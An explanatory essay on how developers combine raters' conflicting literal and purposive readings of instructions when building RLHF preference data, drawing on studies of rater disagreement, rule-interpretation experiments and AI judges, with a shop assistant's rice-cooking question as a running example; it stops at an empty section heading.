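# How Combining Raters' Conflicting Readings of an Instruction Shapes Reward Models and AI Behavior

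## How a rater's reading of an instruction becomes a training signal

Developers train AI assistants partly on people's judgments. Raters compare responses to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer adjusts the assistant to produce more responses like the ones they picked. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though a *rater* can be a person or an AI model doing the same job. Raters often disagree, including about what an instruction asks for. Under a *literal reading*, an instruction requires only what its words say. Under a *purposive reading*, it requires what serves its evident purpose, even where the words say otherwise or don't address the matter. The method used to turn these conflicting judgments into training data may shape how the assistant responds to instructions that raters read differently.

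A kitchenware shop might put an assistant on its website with the instruction "Only answer questions about our products." The shop is the *operator*, the business or developer that deploys an assistant and gives it standing instructions. Suppose a customer who bought a pan there asks how to stop rice sticking in it. A rater who reads the instruction literally will see a question about cooking, which falls outside it. A rater who reads it for its purpose will suppose that the shop wanted to keep the assistant off topics like homework and politics, and would be glad to help a customer get good use out of its pan. The instruction is *underspecified* because it leaves open something a rater needs to know to decide which response is right.

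| Response | Text |
|---|---|
| L | "I can only answer questions about our products, so I can't help with cooking." |
| P | "Rinse the rice until the water runs clear, keep the heat low, and let it stand covered for ten minutes before you stir." |
| M, hedged | "I'm meant to stick to our products, and I'm not sure whether cooking counts. If it does, rinse the rice and keep the heat low. If not, I can tell you about the pan itself." |
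| M, split-the-difference | "This pan heats up quickly, so a lower setting suits foods that stick." |
| D | "The pan is 24 cm wide. Rice can stick to pans." |

L and P are cases of *commitment*, meaning that each follows one reading and gives no sign that another exists. A *hedged response* openly covers both readings or admits doubt about which one the operator meant. A *split-the-difference response* only partly satisfies each reading. The one in the table includes cooking advice, which the literal reader wanted to exclude, and omits the rinsing and resting that the customer needed. M stands for either kind of *middle response* where the distinction does not matter. Literal raters rank L first and purposive raters rank P first, but both rank the clumsy D below M.

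### From a comparison to a trained assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes the standard method. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs. OpenAI asked the contractors to try to infer what the user intended, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The researchers also conceded that a contractor who had not written a prompt might read it differently from the person who had. In the kitchenware shop example, the rater has more to guess because they have to imagine both an absent customer and an absent operator.

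*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) models this guess mathematically. A rater reads the prompt *x*, infers an intent *i*, and compares the responses by how useful each would be given *i*. The training record holds the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but not *i*. The rater's reading is therefore *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a judgment but that the developer does not show to the model learning from it. Two raters might agree completely about how useful L and P would be under each reading and still choose differently because they inferred different intents, and in the data this looks the same as a difference in taste.

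Rating guidelines can influence how raters guess at an instruction's meaning. NVIDIA's guidelines for its public HelpSteer2 dataset, published in *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), reserve the top helpfulness score for a response "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for", which comes close to requiring raters to read for the prompt's purpose. The team still had to clarify for its contractors how to judge helpfulness when a prompt's instructions are unclear. Anthropic's early practice was looser, and according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), the company mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "honest" as they saw fit. The problem, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues, is that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can be consistent,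 so asking the same rater again will not reveal the difference.

The developer next combines the judgments on each pair into a label, by one of the methods described further down, and fits a *reward model*: a model that learns from raters' judgments to give any response a score. The usual bridge between scores and judgments is the *Bradley-Terry model*. In words, the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. In symbols, with *r* for the score,

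P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the sum of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs.

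Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer P to L. If the developer trains the reward model on all 100 votes, the best-fitting gap between their rewards is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the developer trains it only on the majority result, that P won, a wider gap always fits this pair better, and only the rest of the data and the limits of training limit the gap.

In the last step the assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Unchecked, this would push the assistant toward whatever strange text the reward model happens to overrate. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the quantity to maximize became

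r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the assistant in training gives response *y* to prompt *x*, π₀ is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

The size of β strongly affects how a split among raters carries over to the assistant. Suppose L and P start out equally likely and P scores 0.41 higher. With β at 1, the assistant produces P and L in a ratio of 60 to 40, matching the raters' split. With β at 0.1, P becomes more than fifty times as likely as L. A modest majority among raters can therefore become a near-certainty in the assistant's replies, even when the reward model has recorded the split accurately. A hedged reply that the starting model almost never writes also needs a much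 higher score to become common. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same formula and a similar penalty.

### What developers do with split labels

Developers most often combine raters' verdicts by majority vote. The resulting *majority label* records the winning verdict but not the size of the majority, so a 51 to 49 split and a 100 to 0 split produce the same label. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this practice as standard. Ghafouri and colleagues (2026) give a similar account and add that developers filter out or downweight the items on which raters disagree most.

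An *averaged label* records the share of raters who prefer a response, or their mean score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) derives such labels from datasets with several votes per pair, and compares a reward model trained on them with one trained on majority labels.

Averages in published datasets can leave out some of the disagreement among raters. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five raters compare each pair of responses for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a companion to HelpSteer2. The scale ran from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, to discourage fence-sitting. They then kept the three most similar votes, averaged them and rounded to a whole number. They left a pair out of training if those three votes lay more than two points apart or if the average rounded to zero.

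In the shop's example, let L be the first response and P the second. Suppose five raters vote −3, −3, 2, 2 and 3. The three most similar votes are 2, 2 and 3, so the label is 2, a clear win for P, and the rule drops the two literal raters' votes as outliers. If three raters vote −2, 2 and 2, their votes are too far apart and the rule discards the pair. If three vote −1, 1 and 1, the average is near zero and the rule also discards the pair. The averaging rule therefore works as a majority vote in the first case and as a filter in the other two.

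This kind of filtering is common and removes a lot of data. Wang and colleagues dropped about 10% of HelpSteer2's samples because raters' helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Across all stages, they and their contractor excluded roughly half of the individual annotations. In the companion dataset, the two exclusion rules removed 10% and 22% of the pairs. Agreement between raters, on a measure where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.489 in the raw votes to 0.878 after filtering. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the same rules in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has more than 40,000 samples. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset covering several media, lost 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree on which response was better.

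HelpSteer3 justifies removing contested pairs on the grounds that a wide spread in ratings suggests an "overly subjective" task, or raters who missed something important. That reasoning is fair for careless ratings but fits the shop example poorly, because both camps may have read everything carefully. HelpSteer2 acknowledges that some differences come from individual preference rather than misunderstanding. Once the contested pairs are removed, the reward model has to score L and P by extrapolating from items on which raters agreed.

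Other developers collect only one judgment per item, so they never find out whether raters would have disagreed. To save money, OpenAI assigned most of its InstructGPT comparisons to one contractor each, and NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset also had one annotator per response. The reading that enters the data then depends on who happened to be assigned the item. Developers can economize in the same way with AI raters. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) relies on one AI model as its main judge, with three others as a check. When the researchers rebuilt the preference pairs from the other judges' annotations, 91.7% kept their direction and only 1.2% reversed. This suggests that the choice of judge made little difference, but it is weaker evidence that the judges' reading was right, since AI models with similar training may well share a reading.

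The remaining option is to train on every individual label, contradictions included. Meta tried this on data from real users of its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) had three annotators judge each pair and trained Bradley-Terry reward models on three versions of the data: only the unanimous pairs, all the labels, or one label drawn at random for each pair. On test pairs with a unanimous verdict, the models that score each response separately were right 70.9%, 70.6% and 71.0% of the time, respectively, against 66.8% before training. The choice of method seems to make little difference on these pairs, but the annotators had agreed on all of them. On a test set that also included contested pairs, with one annotator's label drawn at random for each pair, accuracy was between 59% and 60%, about the same as before training.

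In a broader comparison, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found large differences between models trained on the same ratings handled in different ways. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender, then fine-tuned seven models with five treatments of the toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating reduced the models' toxicity score by 0.242, averaging by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, using a single rater's verdict by 0.146, and keeping only unanimous items by 0.039. Part of the difference is probably due to the amount of training data, because raters differed on about 85% of the items and requiring unanimity leaves little to train on. Judging toxicity is also very different from interpreting an instruction.

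Little is known about which of these methods the largest companies use today. Chalkidis reviewed the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. He found that Anthropic, in its early work, dropped comparisons in which the rater had expressed only the weakest preference and treated the rest as binary and equal. He found no further detail on how OpenAI filters preference data in its documents from GPT-4 onward, and nothing on filtering in Google's Gemini documents. Public datasets are easier to inspect. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, note that the major ones carry either a single annotator's label or a single consensus label, though NVIDIA has since released HelpSteer2's individual votes. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) finds that research papers, too, often omit how they trained annotators and controlled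 quality, and rightly warns that these omissions don't prove the work wasn't done.

None of these methods was designed for the rice question. Developers adopt them to save money or reduce noise. Yet, as *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out, aggregation determines which interpretations reach the learning system. When a customer asks about the pan, a shop's assistant trained on such data will commit to L or to P, hedge, or blend the two in a way that satisfies neither camp. Which of these three results does each way of handling split labels produce?

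## Experiments on literal and purposive reading by people and AI judges

The effect of combining raters' readings depends partly on how many raters read an instruction literally and how easily features of the task can change their reading. Legal philosophers argued about whether to read rules literally or by their purpose long before anyone ran experiments on the question. In 1958 H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart held that the rule's wording settles the clear cases, such as an ordinary car. Fuller replied with the example of a working Second World War truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but Fuller thought it obvious that the rule does not exclude it, and he concluded that nobody can apply a rule without asking what it is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental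 Jurisprudence* notes that such thought experiments rely on intuitions that a wider audience supposedly shares.

### Rules whose words and purpose conflict

Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested whether people share them. They used rules with a stated purpose, such as a householder's ban on shoes to keep the floor clean. Wearing muddy boots violates both the words and the purpose of that rule, while walking in with clean bare feet violates neither. Literal and purposive readers should disagree about brand-new shoes, which violate only the words, and muddy bare feet, which violate only the purpose. The study asked 200 volunteers to judge cases under four such rules. Participants had an estimated 62% chance of calling a rule broken when the behavior violated only its words, and a 22% chance when it violated only its purpose. Participants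 with legal training showed the same pattern.

Most of those volunteers were Brazilian, but the result also holds for native English speakers. In *Understanding rule enforcement using drift diffusion models*, Engelmann, Hannikainen and colleagues (2024) asked 119 people for quick verdicts on 96 cases each, covering eight rules. Another 124 people judged the same cases with the question reversed. The table uses the shoe rule to illustrate the four kinds of case, but its percentages cover all eight rules.

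| Guest's behavior | What it breaches | Said the guest violated the rule | Said the guest complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy sneakers, dirty carpet | Words and purpose | 95% | 6% |
| New sneakers, clean floor | Words only | 65% | 28% |
| Bare feet, bleeding toe, stained carpet | Purpose only | 26% | 73% |
| Bare feet, clean carpet | Neither | 4% | 93% |

In both kinds of conflict, most verdicts are literal, but a large minority are purposive. If three raters voted independently at these rates, the majority verdict would be literal about 72% of the time when only the wording is violated and about 83% of the time when only the purpose is.

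These minorities may not be a fixed group of purposive readers. Participants took a median of 2.7 to 3.0 seconds on the conflict cases, against 2.3 seconds on the easy ones. Engelmann and colleagues fitted a model in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for "yes" or "no". When a behavior breached only the words, evidence for a violation built up about a quarter as fast as when it breached both words and purpose. With evidence that weak, more verdicts depend on random fluctuations, and the same person could answer differently on another occasion. Some of the disagreement over an instruction may therefore come from inconsistency within each rater. Asking a rater twice would reveal this inconsistency, but not the stable differences that Ghafouri and colleagues describe.

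People also consider things other than a rule's words and stated purpose. In another of Struchiner and colleagues' experiments, a restaurant owner bans dogs because one has disturbed the customers. Participants thought a quiet dog in a purse and a guide dog were both clearly dogs, and that neither bothered customers much. Yet 90% said the quiet dog broke the rule, while only 48% said the guide dog did, presumably because they were thinking of the guide dog's owner. A rater of the kitchenware shop's assistant could likewise favor the rice advice out of sympathy for the customer, without any view about what the shop wanted.

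### How the question changes the reading

The lean toward the text depends on what else the experimenter asks. Struchiner and colleagues gave 364 people clear-cut cases and had them rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the person broke the rule. Some participants were also asked whether the person was morally to blame. Among those participants, cases that breached only the wording scored 4.58 and cases that breached only the purpose scored 3.45. Among participants who weren't asked about blame, the scores were 3.46 and 3.54, so the lean toward the text disappeared. Asking whether the person had breached the wording made no significant difference.

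The researchers offer two explanations. People may assume that two questions asked together are about different things, so once they can record blame separately, they interpret "broke the rule" more narrowly. Alternatively, people may ordinarily understand a rule as only its text, but their moral feelings may distort how they apply that idea until they can express those feelings elsewhere. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. On either account, a rating form that asks for several scores might have a similar effect. Raters who can record overall helpfulness on one scale may treat the instruction-following scale as a question about wording. This extrapolates from blame to helpfulness, but developers could easily test it by varying the form.

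Engelmann and colleagues' participants leaned strongly toward the text even though they answered a single question under mild time pressure, so the speed of a judgment does not fully explain whether it is literal or purposive. These participants saw all four kinds of case in turn under each rule, whereas each person in the blame experiment saw only one kind of conflict. Comparing cases directly may itself encourage analysis. Raters who work through long batches under one set of guidelines are probably closer to Engelmann's participants in this respect.

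The clarity of the wording also matters. Struchiner and colleagues wrote 24 borderline cases, including one about a driver who dictates a text message under a law against texting while driving. They asked separate groups whether each person had broken the rule, breached its text or deserved blame. Across the cases, verdicts on the rule tracked verdicts on the text (a correlation of 0.55) about as closely as they tracked blame (0.61). The rice question is similarly borderline, because a question about cooking in a pan is arguably a question about the pan.

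### Incentives to agree

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (2022), led by Hannikainen, is the largest study of this kind, with 5,794 participants in all and a survey experiment in 15 countries. In one scenario, described in Georgetown Law's *Do People Prefer the Text or the Spirit of the Law?* (2023), a law passed to prevent accidents punishes any driver whose breath shows a trace of alcohol. A driver who has used mouthwash containing alcohol violates only the letter of the law, while one who has taken ecstasy violates only its purpose. Participants tended to follow the letter, but how strongly they did so varied markedly between countries because moral judgments of the act carried more weight in some than in others. Legal experts were more literal than laypeople because they set their moral judgments aside more readily. The percentages in the table above replicate the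 overall tendency to follow the letter.

The team then tested a possible cause with a two-player game. The players could not communicate, and some had an incentive to coordinate their verdicts. That incentive made them stick more closely to a rule's literal meaning. Hannikainen explains this with the idea of a focal point, an option people can converge on because each expects the others to notice it. Both players read the same words, even if they disagree about the rule's purpose or how much that purpose should count in a hard case.

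Paying or screening raters for agreement could plausibly push them toward literal readings, although none of these experiments involved rating AI responses. Suppose the shop's developer keeps only raters who usually match their colleagues. A rater who thinks the shop would welcome the rice advice now has to guess how the others will vote, and may choose the refusal because it seems safer. High agreement would then be poor evidence that the raters had understood the shop, since some of them would be predicting each other's votes.

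This would not happen under every filter. NVIDIA's rule of keeping the three most similar votes gives raters no reason to change their answers unless they know about the rule and it affects them. If the guidelines tell everyone to score for the spirit of the prompt, as HelpSteer2's do, raters who want to match may instead converge on the purposive reading. Unclear wording, as in the rice question, gives them less to converge on. An experiment would settle most of this if it randomly assigned raters to be paid for agreement or at a flat rate and gave both groups instructions whose words and purpose conflict.

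These experiments also differ from rating work in the kind of judgment they ask for. Participants decided whether someone had broken a rule, which is a judgment about past conduct and often involves blame, while a rater chooses the better of two responses. A rater might agree that the rice advice breaks the shop's rule and still prefer it to the refusal. Most participants also knew the rule's purpose because the experimenter had stated it, whereas a rater usually has to guess. The experiments show that a split of roughly two to one or three to one is common when words and purpose conflict, but none of them included a hedged or compromise response, so they don't show how either side would rank one.

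### AI models as judges of written rules

AI judges face a similar problem. In Anthropic's constitutional AI method, a model compares responses against written principles, and its verdicts become training data. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) measured how consistently models apply such principles. They turned 56 principles from Claude's constitution into rules and had five open models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) judge whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied. They sampled 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and tested all 56 rules on 1,000 of them. They used the full sample for the five rules that caused the most disagreement.

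Their measure of disagreement is entropy. If p(y) is the share of judges who give verdict *y* on a conversation, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the possible verdicts.

The entropy of the judges' verdicts is zero when they agree and highest when they divide evenly. With yes-or-no verdicts and logarithms to base 2, a 4 to 1 split among the five models scores 0.72 and a 3 to 2 split scores 0.97. For 20 of the 56 rules, the entropy was above zero in more than half of the conversations.

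That figure can reflect fairly mild disagreement, because one dissenter out of five is enough to raise the entropy above zero. If each judge departed from the usual verdict independently about 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in half of all conversations. The worst rules produced much more disagreement. A rule requiring replies to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" divided the judges in more than 85% of conversations, as did one about recognizing a right to universal equality. By the same calculation, each judge would have to depart from the usual verdict nearly a third of the time. This may be partly because these rules have no obvious bearing on most chats. A reply about a spreadsheet formula expresses no desire to benefit humanity, so a literal judge could fail it, while a purposive judge would see nothing to object to.

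To find out how the judges read rules by default, He and colleagues ran each model three times: with no guidance, with an instruction to read the rule narrowly, and with an instruction to read it broadly. For conversations where the narrow and broad readings gave opposite verdicts, they checked which one the unguided verdict matched. All five models favored the broad reading on average, by varying amounts, but the preference also depended on the rule. Broad readings predominated for a rule about minimizing existential risks to humanity, but most of the models read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly. Telling the judges how to read a rule generally reduced their disagreement.

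The researchers treat "narrow" as the counterpart of textualism and "broad" as the counterpart of purposivism, but the match is imperfect. A broad reading applies a rule to more situations, whereas a purposive reading can also apply it to fewer. Fuller's purposive reading allows the memorial truck into the park, and a purposive reading of the shop's instruction allows the rice question. A model that favors broad readings might instead apply the shop's restriction to the rice question, as the literal raters do.

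*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the opposite way. The researchers had five models write one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with mathematics teachers, then compared scores from an AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with those of trained people on 60 of them. On the remark "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", one model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5. The judge gave it 2 for faithfulness, and its stated reason was that the interpretation introduced information "not explicitly stated". The judge also gave full marks to some interpretations that stayed on the topic of a remark but that people found thin. Han and colleagues conclude that the judge rewarded literal correspondence where people valued inference.

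Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast. The judge in the interview study had to score whether a response stayed grounded in the context and avoided unsupported information. The human raters had other criteria, including whether the sentence captured what the speaker intended, so some of the gap may come from the instructions. The judge may even have been reading its criterion broadly, since a rule against unsupported information can be stretched until every inference violates it. The examples are also extreme because the researchers looked for patterns in the cases where the judge and the humans differed most. They used a single judge, which was not one of the five that He and colleagues used. The two results are compatible if AI judges tend to apply whatever criterion they receive broadly, but these data alone cannot show whether they do. Giving the same judges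 both tasks would help.

More capable judges also disagree about written rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42. The raw agreement is higher because judges with these flagging rates would agree on about 52% of the responses by chance. The researchers designed the test requests to force trade-offs between values, so ordinary requests would probably produce less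 disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to differing interpretations of the Spec rather than mistakes, and one of their examples is close to a literal-purposive split. A parent asks for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant supplies one. o3 passed the response because it contained no false statements. Claude failed it because leaving out well-established theories defeats the Spec's aim of factual accuracy. In a second example, o3 failed an explanation of how banks assess loans because it lacked an explicit disclaimer about financial advice, while Claude accepted the response's statement that it was only an educational example. A literal judge is therefore not always lenient, and the study found no judge that was consistently strict or lenient.

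Combining the same verdicts in two different ways gave very different results. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, the judges' majority vote flagged all five models' responses in 9.7% of cases. When a flag from any one judge was enough, the figure was 49.4%.

### Disagreement as a measure of ambiguity

If conflicting verdicts reveal an unclear rule, they can also serve to measure how unclear it is. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a score called DELTA that works this way. Each rater says whether a policy permits a particular case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. Averaging the first answer with the opposite of the second gives a value *x* for each rater: 1 for clearly permitted, 0 for clearly prohibited, and 0.5 if the two answers conflict. With x̄ as the mean over all raters, the disagreement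 on that case is

d = 4x̄(1 − x̄),

and the policy's score is the average of *d* over all cases. It runs from 0 for full agreement to 1 for an even split.

The score is the exact sum of two parts, one from indecision within individual raters and one from differences between raters. Suppose five raters are sure that the shop's instruction permits the rice advice and five are sure that it forbids it. Then x̄ is 0.5 and *d* is 1, all from differences between raters. If all ten are undecided, *d* is again 1, but all from indecision within raters. An averaged label would be 0.5 in both cases, but the undecided raters might well welcome a hedged response, while the raters who are sure might see it as failing to do what the instruction plainly requires.

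Collecting enough human verdicts is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built a version in which a language model plays the raters, each with a different background and set of concerns. They compared its scores with those from real people's verdicts on 20 university speech policies, each judged by 30 American adults. The simulated and human scores had a rank correlation of 0.48, a moderate match in a single domain. Asking a model how ambiguous a policy was, or how much people would disagree about it, matched the human scores less well. On another set of policies, designed to make apparent clarity misleading, these direct ratings ranked the policies in nearly the reverse of the intended order. A developer who wants to know whether raters will disagree over "Only answer questions about our products" would do better to collect verdicts on cases like the rice question than to ask a model whether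 the wording is clear.

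## What preference datasets show about why raters disagree

Experiments can isolate a conflict between an instruction's words and its purpose, but they don't show how often raters meet such conflicts in ordinary work. Labels from real rating projects are more informative about this, if each rater's labels are published separately. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues published individual raters' labels for two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and looked for the reasons raters disagreed.

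### How often raters diverge and over what

In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, and could call a tie or prefer one response slightly or significantly. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5, so the researchers inferred preferences from the gap between scores, treating one point as slight and two or more as significant. They called a pair *diverging* if the raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, counting the contested pairs that NVIDIA had left out of HelpSteer2's original release. Requiring a significant preference on each side lowers the figures to 11% and 15%.

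The researchers developed ten categories of causes of disagreement from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset. Three of them then coded another 50 pairs from each to see whether they agreed with each other.

| Cause of the split | How the responses differ | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Each follows a different valid interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | Amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
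| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style of creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the assistant treats the task as beyond it | 4% | 4% |
| Comply vs. refuse | One answers and the other declines | 5% | 4% |
| Refuse vs. refuse | Manner of declining | 20% | 0% |
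| Errors | Mistakes or garbled text in a response | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. The coders' agreement was moderate. Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. The samples were small enough that a figure of 20% could easily be off by eight points. If the figures are taken at face value, underspecification contributes to disagreement on about 8% of all MultiPref pairs and 5% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

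One of the underspecified prompts reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a widely used database program. The first response is written in character and describes the server as robust and scalable. The second agrees to pretend, shows the program's command prompt and asks "Now what?" A rater who thinks the user wants to practice database commands will prefer the second, while a rater who sees only a request to play a part may be happy with the first. This is close to a split between purposive and literal readings, but both responses arguably do what the words say, so the raters may only disagree about what pretending involves.

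The underspecification row is a poor estimate of how many splits are between literal and purposive readings. It would include a question about a word with two unrelated meanings, where neither reading is more literal than the other. It would probably leave out the kitchenware shop's L and P, because one declines and the other answers, which makes them a case of "comply vs. refuse". Zhang and colleagues' example for "capabilities" also looks like a literal-purposive split. The prompt is "!! Three x 9 minus s3v3n EQ-uals ??", and one response says the expression is impossible to evaluate, while the other suggests what the user might have meant. Both datasets rely mainly on requests from chatbot users, so the raters presumably saw few standing instructions from operators.

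When an instruction's words conflict with its purpose, raters are likely to disagree about which response in a pair is better. At the rates in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, four independent raters would disagree on roughly 70% to 80% of such pairs. A developer who filters out contested pairs would therefore lose most of the evidence about how raters read these instructions.

Xu and colleagues cite the study as showing that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements are pure annotation error, but its taxonomy can't quite support that conclusion. The error row covers mistakes in the AI responses, which raters may overlook or weigh differently, and there is no row for a rater who was rushed or undecided. Coders looking for a reason can also nearly always find some difference in length or format between two long responses, whether or not it affected anyone's choice.

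### What missing information explains

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on rating toxic comments, distinguishes reducible disagreement, which should shrink as raters get more context, expertise or time, from irreducible disagreement, which stays the same. An experiment in *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) helps to separate the two.

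The researchers started with 3,580 queries from five collections used to test language models. Three models agreed that 1,881 of the queries needed more context, so the researchers had models write follow-up questions and answers to supply it. For example, a follow-up to "Is coffee good for you?" might establish that the user has hypertension. Judges then compared responses from three pairs of AI systems under three conditions. For each pair and condition, three people judged the responses to each of 100 queries, while five AI judges covered the full set. The researchers measured agreement as the average share of judges who chose the most common verdict. The table gives the range across the three pairs of systems.

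| Judges | No context | Context for judges only | Context for judges and responding systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.0–71.3% | 71.3–75.0% | 74.3–76.0% |
| AI judges | 64.0–73.2% | 74.6–81.0% | 74.5–75.9% |

Malaviya and colleagues summarize the gains in agreement from context as roughly 3 to 10 points for AI judges and 3 to 5 for people, but the individual gains for people ranged from 2.7 to 8.7 points. Only the largest gain for people was statistically significant, while all of the AI judges' gains were. Context eliminated about a tenth to a quarter of the human votes that went against the majority.

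The remaining disagreement is larger than it looks from the percentages, because even random ratings score high on this measure. Three people who each chose between two responses by tossing a coin would average 75%. If they also called a tie a fifth of the time, they would average about 65%, close to the score people got without context. Agreement was higher, between 77% and 83%, on the queries where one response met more of the user's stated needs than the other. Even at 80%, three raters might be unanimous in only four cases out of ten.

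Part of the gain may also come from the procedure. People who saw the context had to mark whether each response met each of the user's needs before giving an overall verdict. This checklist could raise agreement by directing everyone to the same criteria, much as the extra question about blame changed verdicts in Struchiner and colleagues' experiments.

Context changed which system won as well as how much the judges agreed. The AI judges reversed their ranking of all three pairs when they saw context, although the responses were the same. People reversed none of their rankings under that condition. But they switched their preference from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o, and from Jamba 1.5 Large to Gemma 2, when the systems had also used the context to write new responses. The responses may have improved, so these reversals don't show that people had misjudged the originals.

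Most of the added context concerned details such as the user's expertise, location or budget. A statement from the shop that it welcomes cooking questions would be much more relevant to the rice question, and would probably persuade any rater who chose the refusal only because the shop's wishes were unclear. It might not persuade a rater who thinks an assistant should follow the instruction's words until the shop changes them. Participants in the rule experiments disagreed even when they knew the rule's purpose, which suggests that added context would not resolve much of the disagreement between literal and purposive readings.

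Narrowing the question can also raise agreement. For *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), two experts judged 250 responses, each for compliance with a single constraint, and their agreement score was 0.94. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others here, and constraints in a benchmark are probably clearer than a typical shop's instructions. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) also tests judgments about single constraints. Its annotators agreed strongly, but the paper still acknowledges that some constraints have several reasonable interpretations.

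### Preferring one response while accepting another

A rater who prefers P may still find L acceptable. A forced choice between them hides this, so it can make two camps look more opposed than they are. *Hidden Consensus* examined this problem in Malaysia by letting people accept as many responses as they liked. The study covers 107 prompts on matters such as religion, language and work. For each prompt, three participants marked three AI responses as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses won majority acceptance. A rule that keeps only the top response would discard the others that most participants accepted.

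One prompt was about the use of Malay in a private company. All three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice about corporate life, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and the norms of private business. A single-winner rule would record only the first response as right, even though most of the group also accepted the second.

The study had only 20 participants, and its 79% figure reflects how readily they accepted responses. They accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. They were told that there was no single correct answer, which encouraged this. If acceptances at that rate fell at random, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more responses accepted by a majority. Under a stricter test, 21.5% of prompts had several responses that all three participants accepted, compared with about 18% by chance.

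The researchers checked whether some participants had accepted everything, and found no link between how many responses a participant accepted and how often that person's choices had majority support. This is a weak test because there were only 20 participants and 72% of all responses had majority support, so even someone who accepted everything would mostly have chosen responses that the majority supported. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that they saw merit in several responses.

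For the shop, acceptability ratings would help distinguish a mild split from a serious one. If most literal raters can tolerate P, the developer loses little by training the assistant to give it. The Malaysian study can't show whether people would tolerate a hedged response equally well, because its three response positions didn't stay distinct. The researchers had intended one response to each prompt to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position, but the models often drifted toward cautious answers.

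### Labels without a stable preference

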